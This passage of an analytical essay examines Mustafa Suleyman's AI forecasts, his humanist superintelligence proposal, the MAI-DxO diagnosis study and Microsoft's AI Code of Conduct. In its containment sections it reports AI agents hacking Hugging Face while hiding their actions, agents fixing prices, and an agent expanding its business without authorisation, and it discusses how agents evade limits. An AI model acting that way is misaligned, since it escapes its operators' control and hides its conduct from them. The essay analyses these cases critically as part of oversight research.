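The best argument for Suleyman's forecast is how fast AI is improving. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI's odds of success rose about sevenfold in roughly eight months, from 1 to 39 to about 1 to 5. If the odds kept improving at that rate, the best model would pass half the projects in early 2027, well within his window. If the score rose by a constant number of percentage points each month, it would reach half in early 2028, after his window closes. Two scores aren't enough to show which curve is right. The newer models also had better tools, including a second AI that criticised each draft, so some of the gain didn't come from the models.

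Experienced users have been impressed too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It turned his small USB keyboard into a games console on its first try, with no public instructions to follow. But his definition excludes "most actual jobs", because they involve more than using a computer.

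According to The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026), people who predict the end of office work underestimate what other people's jobs entail, and producing some things faster may create more coordination and decision-making for humans. If a marketing team can make 50 versions of an advertisement in an afternoon, somebody has to choose one and get the lawyers to approve it.

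In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Companies have to reorganise before they can use a new model's capabilities. He still expects future jobs to be radically different, so he disagrees with Suleyman mainly about how fast the change will happen.

Narayanan's argument counts against the claim that AI *will do* most professional tasks by August 2027, but it has little bearing on whether AI *can* do them. If doing a task means completing a set assignment from a clear brief, AI can probably do most of them already. If a professional has to be able to use the result without checking it, the evidence from Epoch and the Remote Labor Index suggests that AI still has a long way to go. Most of this work is very unlikely to be running without people in ordinary firms by August 2027, even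 if the models keep improving quickly, because companies would have to change more in the next eight months than they have in the past few years.

### A much earlier date than in 2024

In December 2024, Suleyman forecast that AI would do most knowledge work in five to ten years, which meant between December 2029 and December 2034. Fourteen months later, he forecast that it would do most professional tasks in 2027, at least two years and four months sooner.

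The 12-to-18-month forecast can be consistent with his estimate of two to five hardware generations for AGI, because his definition of AGI also required learning physical labour. An AI could take over office work in 2027 and still need years to learn plumbing. His two dates for knowledge work are harder to reconcile, and it seems more natural to say he changed his mind.

He seems to have shortened his forecast quickly. In November 2025 his forecast for project managers and marketing people was still five years, and three months later it was 18 months at most. According to Stellar Moments, he also expects AI to pass his modern Turing test during 2026, about a year earlier than he had indicated in December. No public trial of an AI-run business has come close to passing.

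Progress in coding may explain why Suleyman moved the date. In June, he told Decoder that AI had caught up with humans at coding in the previous six months, a period that would include his Financial Times interview. If so, he was betting that law, accounting and marketing would follow programming within about a year, even though programmers were still reviewing and debugging what the AI wrote.

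## Humanist superintelligence: what the 2025 proposal says

On 6 November 2025, the day he announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, Suleyman published an essay about the kind of AI he wanted the team to build. He called it humanist superintelligence (HSI) and defined it as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people".

That definition rules out very little, because every AI company claims to serve people. The limits he adds are more distinctive. An HSI would start from a specific problem, such as diagnosing illness, and would "tend towards the domain specific". It would have limited autonomy and stay subordinate to people.

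Suleyman published a shorter version, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), a day later on the opinion site Project Syndicate. In it he wrote that "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence". This is stricter than the earlier wording, "tend towards", which leaves room for exceptions, including one of his own examples.

Suleyman puts avoiding harm ahead of speed. In an interview for *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he called himself an accelerationist but said that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". He accepted that developers would have to give up some capability to keep people in control.

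He also promised that HSI would support and grow human roles rather than take them away. This promise is consistent with his later forecast about professional tasks only if automation creates enough new work to replace what it removes, and the essay doesn't argue that it will.

### Rejecting the race

Suleyman writes that Microsoft rejects "narratives about a race to AGI". He would rather judge AI by whether it improves people's lives than by who builds it first.

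Albergotti nonetheless reported the news as Microsoft joining the race for superintelligence. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Microsoft, doktorları geride bırakacak "tıbbi süper zeka" ekibi kurdu* noted that Meta had set up its own superintelligence lab in June 2025 and offered signing bonuses of more than $100 million. Suleyman's essay mentions "immense competitive pressure" and ends by inviting researchers to apply for jobs.

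A company can compete without thinking that winning is all that matters, so this isn't quite hypocrisy. But rejecting the race means more if the company gives something up to do it. The Project Syndicate version names an unbounded entity with total autonomy as the one thing Microsoft will avoid "at all costs". Nobody could build one in 2025, so Microsoft gave up nothing by promising not to. It would be harder to forgo a profitable system that a rival was already selling.

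### Why a narrower system might be easier to control

Suleyman admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people would control an AI that keeps getting smarter. He proposes humanist superintelligence (HSI) as a way to avoid this problem. He writes that HSI "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" because it would be a series of focused systems.

He hardly argues for this, but it's easy to see why it might be true. An AI that only diagnoses illness doesn't need a bank account or permission to run software. If it fails, it misdiagnoses people, which is serious, but hospitals already look for such mistakes. Testers can also compare its answers with known diagnoses, whereas nobody can write a test for everything a general AI might do.

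The safety of a narrow AI system depends a lot on whether its abilities are narrow or only its job. DeepMind's AlphaGo could play Go but couldn't write an email. A general language model that a hospital uses only for diagnosis can still write software or a persuasive letter. Restricting the model to diagnosis makes it safer, but somebody could remove the restrictions.

An AI limited to a single domain can also be dangerous. One that was superhuman only at virology could help to design a vaccine or a pathogen. The danger depends on who can use the system and for what, which limiting it to one domain does not control.

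Suleyman is inconsistent about how much safety he promises. At one point he says HSI offers the benefits of science without the "uncontrollable risks". Near the end, he hopes it can avoid "some of the risks", which is a much easier claim to defend.

### Companions, medicine and clean energy

The essay describes three uses for HSI.

The first is an AI companion for everyone who wants one. It would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, and it would disagree with them when that was in their interest. It would also work alongside teachers and adapt lessons to each student. Suleyman gives no date for this.

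He expects the second, medical superintelligence, "in the next few years". He uses the term to mean expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, plus planning and prediction in working hospitals. DonanımHaber quotes him giving a narrower range of two to three years, or November 2027 to November 2028. iAfrica reports that he told the Guardian earlier in 2025 that near-perfect diagnostic AI could be available within a decade. The two forecasts are compatible, since even expert doctors are far from perfect.

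The third is energy. Suleyman predicts "cheap and abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040", with AI playing a big part. He expects AI to help with lighter batteries, better use of power grids, carbon removal and, eventually, fusion power, though he gives no date for fusion.

Energy could become cheap, as Suleyman forecasts, without any help from AI. If prices kept falling at their past rates, which he puts at about 9% a year for solar power and 11% for batteries, then by the end of 2039 solar power would cost a little over a quarter of its 2025 price and batteries about a fifth. Many people would call that cheap. To credit AI, we would need to see prices falling faster than before, or a particular invention that depended on AI. His forecast that energy will be "abundant" is even harder to check, because he doesn't say how much would be enough.

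### How MAI-DxO reaches a diagnosis

Suleyman's main evidence for HSI is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a set of instructions and procedures that makes an existing language model work through a medical case in stages. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which Suleyman co-authored, describes the system and its first test.

The model plays five doctors in turn. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with a probability for each. Another picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart. A third looks for evidence that the leading diagnosis is wrong, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then decides whether to ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

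In one published transcript, a 63-year-old woman had breathlessness and swelling, and scans showed thickened tissue around her heart and major blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, MAI-DxO's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune condition. Its second was Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the body, and its third was lymphoma. MAI-DxO ordered a cheap blood test for the antibody IgG4, and the level was normal.

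Nori and colleagues say that the system updates its probabilities "in a Bayesian manner", which means using this rule:

*new probability = old probability × chance of this result with that disease ÷ overall chance of this result*

The transcript doesn't give the probabilities, but some invented numbers show how the rule works:

| Disease | Before the test | Chance of a normal IgG4 level | After a normal result |
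|---|---|---|---|
| IgG4-related disease | 50% | 20% | 18% |
| Erdheim-Chester disease | 30% | 90% | 49% |
| Lymphoma | 20% | 90% | 33% |

The test is useful because its result depends on which disease the patient has. If all three diseases gave a normal result 90% of the time, the result wouldn't change the probabilities, and even a cheap test would be a waste of money. In the transcript, MAI-DxO did move Erdheim-Chester to the top and IgG4-related disease to the bottom. It then ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays, and both results looked like Erdheim-Chester.

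In another case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the orchestrator, identified antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering anything and got the diagnosis right for $795.

### How Microsoft built the test

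Microsoft used 304 consecutive teaching cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these detailed accounts of puzzling patients because they are difficult and instructive.

A doctor or an AI sees two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. A language model called the "Gatekeeper" has the full case file and reveals only what they specifically request. It refuses vague requests, so a doctor has to order a named blood test rather than "blood work". Another model scores the final diagnosis from one to five, and a four or five counts as correct. Each visit costs a nominal $300, and test prices are based on those of a large American health system.

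The published cases often lacked a result that somebody asked for. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available", but this hinted that the request was off track, so Microsoft had it invent a result consistent with the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's real and invented answers and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

Invented results could still make the cases easier. A model that had access to the woman's diagnosis invented her IgG4 level, biopsy and X-ray results. Such a model may produce textbook results, whereas real ones are often ambiguous. This would help doctors as well as AI, so it would affect their scores more than the comparison between them.

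### Do doctors "max out" at 20%?

Suleyman writes that MAI-DxO reached 85% on these cases, while "human doctors max out at about 20%" and order many more expensive tests. These are the results that Nori and colleagues reported:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
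| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels at once | 85.5% | $7,184 |

About 20% was the doctors' *average*. The best doctor got 41%.

The claim about cost is wrong for the version he cites. The 85.5% version cost about 2.4 times as much per case as the doctors, because it ran several panels on each patient and the total included every test they ordered. A cheaper version scored 79.9% and cost less than the doctors, which is impressive on its own. Suleyman combined the first version's accuracy with the second version's savings.

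He also overstates the orchestrator's contribution. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% with only a short prompt, so Microsoft's orchestrator added at most seven points. Its main benefit was achieving a similar score at less than a third of the cost.

The AI's score covers all 304 cases, whereas the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. This difference doesn't seem to have favoured the AI, which did slightly better on the recent cases than on the full set. Many of the recent cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised those answers.

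The conditions the doctors worked under are a bigger problem. The 21 doctors, from the United States and Britain, had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions into a chat window, spent about 12 minutes on each case, and weren't allowed to search the web or use AI. According to Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), they also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult.

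The doctors weren't allowed to search because the cases are online and they could have looked up the answers. But a family doctor who suspects a rare cancer normally refers the patient to a specialist, and Microsoft didn't test any specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether the AI should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. For a patient choosing between an AI and a hospital, the right comparison is clearly with the team.

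### What happens with more ordinary patients?

None of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy, so the test can't show how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose a serious disease in somebody who only had a cold.

Such false alarms matter a lot when a disease is rare. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the disease, and an AI detects 85% of those who do but wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. Out of 100,000 patients, it would flag 85 who were ill and 4,995 who weren't, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. Each false alarm could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

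Later studies tested conditions closer to ordinary care. On 30 April 2026, the journal Science published a study of real emergency department records. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

Science then published a peer-reviewed study of MAI-DxO on 22 October. As IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the doctors could now use reference materials. The study also added 325 cases from a database of emergency patients who were admitted to a hospital ward.

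| Cases | AI | Doctors | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, doctors without references (2025) | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 |
| Journal cases, doctors with references (October 2026) | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 |
| Simulated emergency cases, doctors with references (October 2026) | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 |
| Real emergency records (April 2026) | 67% | 55% | 12 |

The AI's lead shrinks as the test gets closer to a doctor's normal work. Some of this may be a coincidence, since the studies used different models and marking schemes. But it makes sense that doctors trail AI most on rare diseases they may never have seen. AI was still ahead every time, which is strong evidence that it could be useful as a second opinion.

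In the October results, the orchestrator, MAI-DxO, also raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash more than that of the stronger GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the journal cases at $8,400 per case, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. MAI-DxO added about four points and saved about $3,000 per case. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

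A stronger model doesn't always make the orchestrator redundant, though. Inc. Russia reported that Microsoft's orchestrator raised GPT-5.5's score on the journal cases from 72% to almost 87%. But on emergency cases, which involved more typical patients, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, and GPT-5 also gained almost nothing.

A correct diagnosis is only part of treating someone. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the open question was how to bring AI into clinical work "in ways that actually improve care". Patients can be frightened or forgetful, while the Gatekeeper replies in clean clinical language. MAI-DxO mainly trades accuracy against money, but a test may also hurt or take a week to come back.

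Trials with real patients have begun elsewhere. In October 2026, Google and Beth Israel, a medical centre in Boston, published a study in The Lancet in which Google's AMIE system took part in urgent-care visits while doctors watched. Microsoft plans to evaluate MAI-DxO at Beth Israel too. Patients who agree will interact with the system alongside their usual care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This comparison is a sensible first step, but it can't show whether patients would do better if doctors followed the AI's advice.

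Suleyman's forecast runs until November 2028, about two years from now. AI may already diagnose written cases as well as he promised, but the other half of his definition, planning and prediction in working hospitals, is much less certain. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) quotes him as saying that in 2027 the industry will be on the verge of a big advance in processing medical records, which could let AI predict how a patient's condition will develop. That would leave little time to prove that the advance works in hospitals before the forecast's deadline.

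### Is a medical AI a superintelligence?

People usually mean something much broader by "superintelligence". *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes it as an artificial mind that surpasses human thinking "across all domains". Suleyman similarly defines it in his Project Syndicate article as AI that exceeds human performance "at all tasks". A few paragraphs later, he calls for *domain-specific* superintelligence, which can't exist under that definition.

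If superhuman performance in one domain is enough, superintelligence already existed in 2016, when AlphaGo was superhuman at Go. And "expert-level" diagnosis doesn't sound superhuman.

Suleyman could reasonably reply to this last point that no doctor is an expert in every branch of medicine, so an AI with expert skill in all of them would surpass any individual doctor. He could also say that the label matters less than the benefit, since a patient with a rare disease won't care whether the AI that identified it has skills outside medicine.

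But Suleyman also makes a larger promise, that humanist superintelligence can give humanity "almost all the benefits of AI" without the most extreme risks. Keeping that promise would require many systems, covering science, business and education as well as medicine and energy, and something to coordinate them. Together, they would look a lot like the general superintelligence he wants to avoid, and the control problems would return.

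### A companion for everyone has no single domain

The first application on Suleyman's list, an AI companion, is the hardest to fit into his definition. A companion that teaches algebra, organises a week and comforts someone after a divorce isn't specific to any domain. It also needs some autonomy to get things done.

He could answer that HSI only *tends* towards single domains, but then the exception is a product he wants to offer to everyone. His best reply is that a companion doesn't have to be superintelligent. It could be a fairly ordinary assistant that passes hard questions to specialist systems and asks permission before it acts. Microsoft already seems to be moving in this direction. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes Copilot Health, a preview service that combines a user's medical records with data from wearable devices. Microsoft expects it to improve with the specialist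 model it is building with the Mayo Clinic.

Limiting a companion's powers, however, wouldn't remove its main risk, which is its influence over the person using it. A lonely user might follow bad advice from an AI that could access only the conversation. Suleyman wants companions to support human connection rather than replace it, but whether they behave that way depends on alignment, the problem that narrower systems were supposed to make less severe.

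Most of the work of building HSI may be general too. The team's page, *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025), lists five recruitment areas: pre-training, post-training, multimodal, infrastructure and products. None is a field like medicine or energy. Even MAI-DxO runs on general models, and it is narrow because of the job Microsoft gives them.

### If rivals don't accept the limits

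Suleyman raises this objection himself, writing that there is "a collective action problem" because less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely.

If the limits slowed every lab down by a year, they would all finish a year later and none would fall behind. But if only Microsoft accepts them, it falls a year behind and another lab builds the unsafe system anyway. Each lab would prefer that they all accept the limits, but each has a reason to drop them if it expects the others to. HSI can make Microsoft's own AI safer, but it can't keep "humanity in the driving seat" unless other companies adopt something similar.

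In the essay, Suleyman proposes that companies and governments coordinate, starting with an open discussion. He doesn't call for a treaty, inspections or penalties, and an open discussion won't restrain a company that thinks it can win.

A more promising reply is that the limits might help Microsoft compete. Albergotti argues that its business customers aren't asking for superintelligence and would be happy with average intelligence that was extremely reliable. If he is right, a controllable AI could outsell a more powerful but less reliable one. But this advantage depends on customers seeing the danger and being the ones it would harm. They might still buy an AI that did their work reliably but was dangerous to everyone else.

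Microsoft also benefits from research it might want others to limit. MAI-DxO, Suleyman's best example of humanist superintelligence, got its best results with models from OpenAI, which had to build powerful general systems before Microsoft could apply them to a narrow medical task. If every lab had built only domain-specific AI, MAI-DxO would have had no model to run on.

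## Limits on autonomy, and what Microsoft has built

Humanist superintelligence only works if people can limit what a very capable AI does. Suleyman calls this containment and thinks it has to come before alignment. In 2026 Microsoft drafted rules for its models along these lines. Meanwhile, his team released a general reasoning model and the company kept developing agents.

### Why containment comes first

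In *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman used "containment" to mean society's ability to control a technology and, if necessary, shut it down. They applied the idea to synthetic biology as well as AI. Much of the work of containment would fall to governments. Around the time the book came out, Suleyman called for three kinds of governance, modelled on those for climate change, financial stability and arms control. He told Bloomberg in December 2025 that he still wanted them but saw no need for emergency regulation.

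By January 2026 he was using the word more narrowly, to mean limits on a particular AI system. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) covers his 7 January post on X, in which he argued that alignment without enforceable limits is little more than "asking nicely".

One good reason to agree with him is that limits are easier to check than motives. A company that lets an AI draft payments but not send them can try to send one from the AI's account and see whether the bank refuses. There is no similar check for good intentions. An AI that behaves well in a thousand trials might have the right aims, or the trials might not have given it a reason to misbehave.

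But limits also make an AI less useful. If it can't send payments, someone else has to pay the suppliers. The more work a company wants its AI to do alone, the more access it has to grant, and the more it depends on the AI being aligned.

Containment can also fail. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they were doing. Suleyman called the hack "a warning shot" in a Reuters interview (Business Standard, *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*). It supports his view that containment needs more work. It also suggests that developers can't finish containment and then move on to alignment, because a more capable AI may find gaps that earlier ones missed.

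Having both protections is still better than having one, but the benefit is smaller than you would get by multiplying their failure rates. Suppose an AI attempts something harmful in 1 task in 100, and its limits fail to stop 1 attempt in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, harm occurs in 1 task in 10,000. But an AI that will do anything to finish a task is also likely to look for a way around its limits. If it gets around them half the time, harm occurs in 1 task in 200.

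### The promise to stop

Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might "run away from us" until it could prove the system would remain safe. He called containment and alignment "red lines". He also agreed that Microsoft wouldn't release a superintelligence until it was confident of controlling it.

The promise about development is much stronger than the one about release. A company that only promises not to release a dangerous system can still train it and use it internally, and the system could escape from there.

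Proof is also a very high standard. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without failing, its developer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. At a million tasks a day, that still allows up to 1,000 daily failures. The trials also provide little evidence about situations that nobody thought to include. Taken literally, Suleyman's promise would stop work on any system that looked capable of escaping, probably for a long time.

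Deciding which systems those are is difficult. Suleyman named three capabilities that make an AI riskier: setting its own goals, improving its own code and acting autonomously. In December 2025 he saw no sign that AI was improving itself or operating autonomously, but he expected such capabilities to begin emerging within five years, or maybe ten. He wanted companies to declare how close they were to reaching them.

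He gave no threshold for any of them, and all three come in degrees. An AI that writes code for training the next model already helps to improve AI, even if an engineer approves every line.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is more specific. Microsoft uses it to assess its most advanced models for several dangerous abilities, including expert-level AI research without human help. It defines loss of control as a model undermining human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. This usefully defines the disaster, but a company that waited for it to happen would stop too late. To keep his promise, Suleyman needs an earlier trigger, such as a model reaching a set level of skill at AI research.

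### What the Code of Conduct forbids

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), published on 14 September 2026, is a 37-page draft of rules for Microsoft's own models. Suleyman described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models. The draft took five to six months to prepare, so work began around the time he gave up running Copilot.

The code takes precedence over the policies of the operator (the organisation that deploys the model), and those policies take precedence over the user's instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), operators and users can adjust a model's behaviour but can't override two groups of rules.

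The Absolute Constraints mostly cover requests people might make of a model. They prohibit help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, child sexual abuse, large-scale manipulation and mass surveillance of civilians. Authorised security researchers can still get help with defensive work, including building a sample attack to test a weakness. For other risky requests, a model has to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the downside of refusing someone with a legitimate purpose.

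The Human Control Requirements apply to the model's own conduct, and they are the closest thing to a definition of the "limited autonomy" in Suleyman's 2025 essay. Here is what they might mean for an AI running an online shop:

| The model must | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down | It cancels a factory order when the owner tells it to, even if the deposit is lost |
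| Stay within its authorised scope and not start goals on its own | It doesn't begin trading shares because lunch boxes are selling badly |
| Not escalate its access | It doesn't raise the limit on its own payment card |
| Not hide traces of its actions from auditors | It leaves its failed orders in the records |
| Stop when its authorisation expires | It doesn't reorder stock after the trial ends |

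According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model that can't finish a task without breaking a rule is supposed to fail the task. Training a model to do this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model earns one point for finishing a task and none for stopping, and evaluators catch 20% of violations. If a caught violation also scores zero, a model that breaks the rule averages 0.8 points, while one that stops gets none. Stopping scores better only if the penalty for a caught violation is more than four points. Microsoft therefore has to punish violations more heavily than honest failures, or get much better at catching them.

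The code also requires models to communicate in ways that people can understand. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report, says this applies to a model's reasoning and its messages to other AI systems, so that researchers or monitoring software can follow what the model is doing. In the simulated vending competition, for example, people could tell that the agents were fixing prices only because their emails were readable. The rule won't be enough to detect a model whose reasoning is readable but misleading.

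### How it enters training, and who enforces it

When the draft came out, Microsoft hadn't trained any of its existing models on it. The public had six weeks to comment, until late October. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version by the end of 2026 and use it to guide model development from 2027.

Microsoft has also designed a first set of tests, the Humanist AI Evaluations. InfoCom reports that they cover 15 behaviours, from transparency to supporting human autonomy, and break each one into smaller traits that an evaluator can score. In one scenario, a user seeks an emotional bond, and the model has to be clear that it is artificial. In another, a user stops a file transfer halfway, and the model has to stop without undoing the finished part unless asked. The model should also refuse to make a high-stakes personal decision for someone.

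The file-transfer scenario is clever because an AI that tidied up without asking would probably be trying to help. But the published examples are synthetic conversations generated by MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's own reasoning model. Even if a model's reply is that it would stop a transfer, it may not stop one when it has real files and a deadline. Testing that requires giving it tools and watching what it does. Microsoft acknowledges other problems, including that the 15 behaviours can conflict and that nobody has settled how to measure human wellbeing.

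Under Suleyman's distinction between alignment and containment, most of the code is alignment. It is a manual for training models to accept limits, and those limits still depend on the model complying. Containment would be the restriction itself, such as a payment system that rejects any order above $500 from the AI. The code requires models to use only the access they need, but somebody at Microsoft or the customer's company has to withhold the rest.

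The code is still useful, because an AI that doesn't resist its limits is easier to contain, and most violations will probably come from carelessness rather than a determined attempt to escape. But Suleyman's January argument implies that the external limits matter most, and the code covers them in much less detail than the model's behaviour.

Microsoft is also the main enforcer of the code. Its models are to go through safety evaluations, attacks by testers, reviews before and after release, and monitoring for misuse. According to Microsoft, responsibility for AI policy starts with Nadella and runs through senior management, and a board committee provides oversight. The code doesn't replace legal or external safety processes, as Infobae's *Microsoft comparte el Código de Conducta que guiará el desarrollo* (2026) notes, so governments can still enforce the law. But no outside body seems to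 have the power to decide that a model has broken the code and must come off the market.

An earlier case shows why outside scrutiny helps. In 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that they might be supporting mass surveillance. Microsoft had at first said it had no evidence that its customer was breaking its terms. Suleyman told Bloomberg that the company acted as soon as it knew, and conceded that it was hard to have confidence in such controls. The code now forbids helping with mass surveillance, but Microsoft acknowledges that some organisations in national security and public safety may need capabilities that ordinary customers can't get. Outsiders will find it difficult to check how far those exceptions go.

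Hennis (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code binds the models Microsoft makes but not the ones it hosts for other companies. This is the code's biggest gap. In June 2026 Suleyman still said that OpenAI's models powered most of what Microsoft did. If that remains true in 2027, most of the AI work in Microsoft's products will come from models not trained on its code of conduct.

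### Earning and owning

Suleyman has also told the BBC that AI should never set its own objectives, earn money or own assets. This seems to conflict with his best-known test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

The two don't strictly contradict each other. If a person provides the money, registers the shop in their own name and keeps the profit, the AI has made $900,000 for that person and owns nothing. Andon Market works this way, since Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff. A person also sets the objective, because the test begins with a human instruction.

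It's less clear what counts as the AI's own objective. Suleyman thought an AI would need to break its goal into subgoals to pass the test. Finding a factory is obviously a subgoal of selling lunch boxes. But in the simulated vending competition, Claude Opus 5 tried to become a wholesaler to its rivals, which might be a sensible way to make money or a new business that nobody authorised. An owner who wanted to rule this out would have to forbid it in advance or require the AI to ask first.

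The ban on ownership is presumably meant to stop an AI from using its profits to buy more computing power or hire people without anyone's permission. If someone else owns the profits, they can cut off the funds. But an AI can spend money it doesn't legally own if, for example, it has the password to a cryptocurrency wallet. To give the protection Suleyman wants, the ban would have to cover control of money, but an AI needs some control of money to pass his test.

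A person could supervise a business like this for a small fraction of what it earns. Suppose a lunch box costs $5 to make and sells for $20. Leaving out advertising, fees and returns, the AI has to sell 60,000 to make $900,000. If it orders 10,000 at a time, a person has to approve six factory orders. If one customer in 20 writes in and the same person spends a minute checking each reply, the 3,000 replies take 50 hours, or about two hours a week for six months.

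An AI could therefore make the money under close supervision, but the result would be much less impressive as a test of AI. The six approvals cover the most important decisions, since one of them could stop 10,000 leaking lunch boxes. Making the million with nobody checking would be a more convincing pass. Suleyman treated full autonomy as the more advanced achievement in 2023, but it would also be more worrying under the rules he now supports.

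Suleyman could reply that testing for an ability isn't the same as wanting people to use it. Laboratories test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they hope it can't. Bhaskar and Suleyman called the test a warning. But Suleyman has also presented this kind of AI as something to build. In January 2026, the press was reporting his latest version of the test one day before he posted his warning that you can't steer what you can't control.

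The test would fit his current views better if it also measured whether the owner could control the AI. The owner could tell the AI to stop halfway through, or lower its spending limit just as a product started to sell. An AI that made the million but ignored the order or the new limit would fail. None of Suleyman's versions of the test includes such a check.

The ban on owning assets also fits the code's rejection of legal personhood, welfare and rights for AI. Suleyman disagrees openly with Anthropic here, and called its speculation about whether its model Claude is conscious "really, really dangerous", according to Roth in *Microsoft AI head calls out Anthropic for acting like Claude is conscious*. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude describes the company as "deeply uncertain" whether it could have sentience or moral status. Microsoft's code states that its models are "not conscious"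 and that nobody should design them to imitate consciousness.

### What the team has released

Suleyman's team presented seven models for images, voice, transcription, coding and reasoning at Microsoft's Build conference in June 2026. He told the audience that "we need an AI that places humanity first", as TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* (2026) reports. Most of the seven have narrow jobs, such as turning speech into text.

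MAI-Thinking-1 is Microsoft's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Willison (2026) gives its size as one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, of which 35 billion are active at once. Using only 3.5% of the parameters at a time means a large model needs much less computation to run. At launch it was available only to selected partners. Microsoft claimed that people preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons, but this was the company's own evaluation.

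Microsoft AI advertises the model for "the complex problems that matter most", which doesn't limit it to a particular domain. In his 2025 essay, Suleyman wanted systems that "tend towards the domain specific", so a general model doesn't break any promise, and his team may need one as the basis for specialised systems in medicine or energy. But a month after the essay, he told Bloomberg that Microsoft could now work on methods with the potential to exceed human performance "at all tasks". That sounds much more like the general superintelligence he warns about than a series of focused tools.

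The June model probably wasn't dangerous enough to test his promise to stop, but a later one might be. In October 2026, Suleyman claimed that his team had a stronger base model, meaning one that has learned from large amounts of data but hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. Nobody outside Microsoft has verified this internal result, and it's weak evidence of how good the finished model will be. Microsoft could still apply the code to it, because developers teach most rules of conduct after this first stage, but the model is gaining its general abilities before the rules are final.

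Microsoft's agents fit the limits better. Copilot Actions, which Suleyman described to Bloomberg in December 2025, can open browser tabs, click buttons and buy things. It was still experimental then and sometimes bought the wrong item, but Suleyman said it would "always ask you permission" before its next action, which he thought made it quite safe.

Requiring permission limits an agent's autonomy, but that limit tends to weaken over time. If buying a present takes 40 clicks and the agent asks about each one, the customer would be quicker doing it alone. A sensible design would ask only before spending money or sharing personal details. As the agent improves, customers will want it to ask less often, and many will approve requests without reading them. Microsoft has a commercial reason to allow this, since agents are meant to save people time. In the same interview, Suleyman named autonomous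 action as one of the three capabilities he considers risky and called it "highly likely" that people would be buying Christmas presents through an autonomous agent within a year.

His team also makes a model for agents, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which Microsoft describes as lightweight and "agentic". Microsoft has built it into its programming tools. An agent that edits code is useful and usually easy to supervise, because programmers can review its changes and reverse them. If the code belongs to an AI laboratory, the agent is also a small step towards AI that helps to build AI.

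### A warning without a pause

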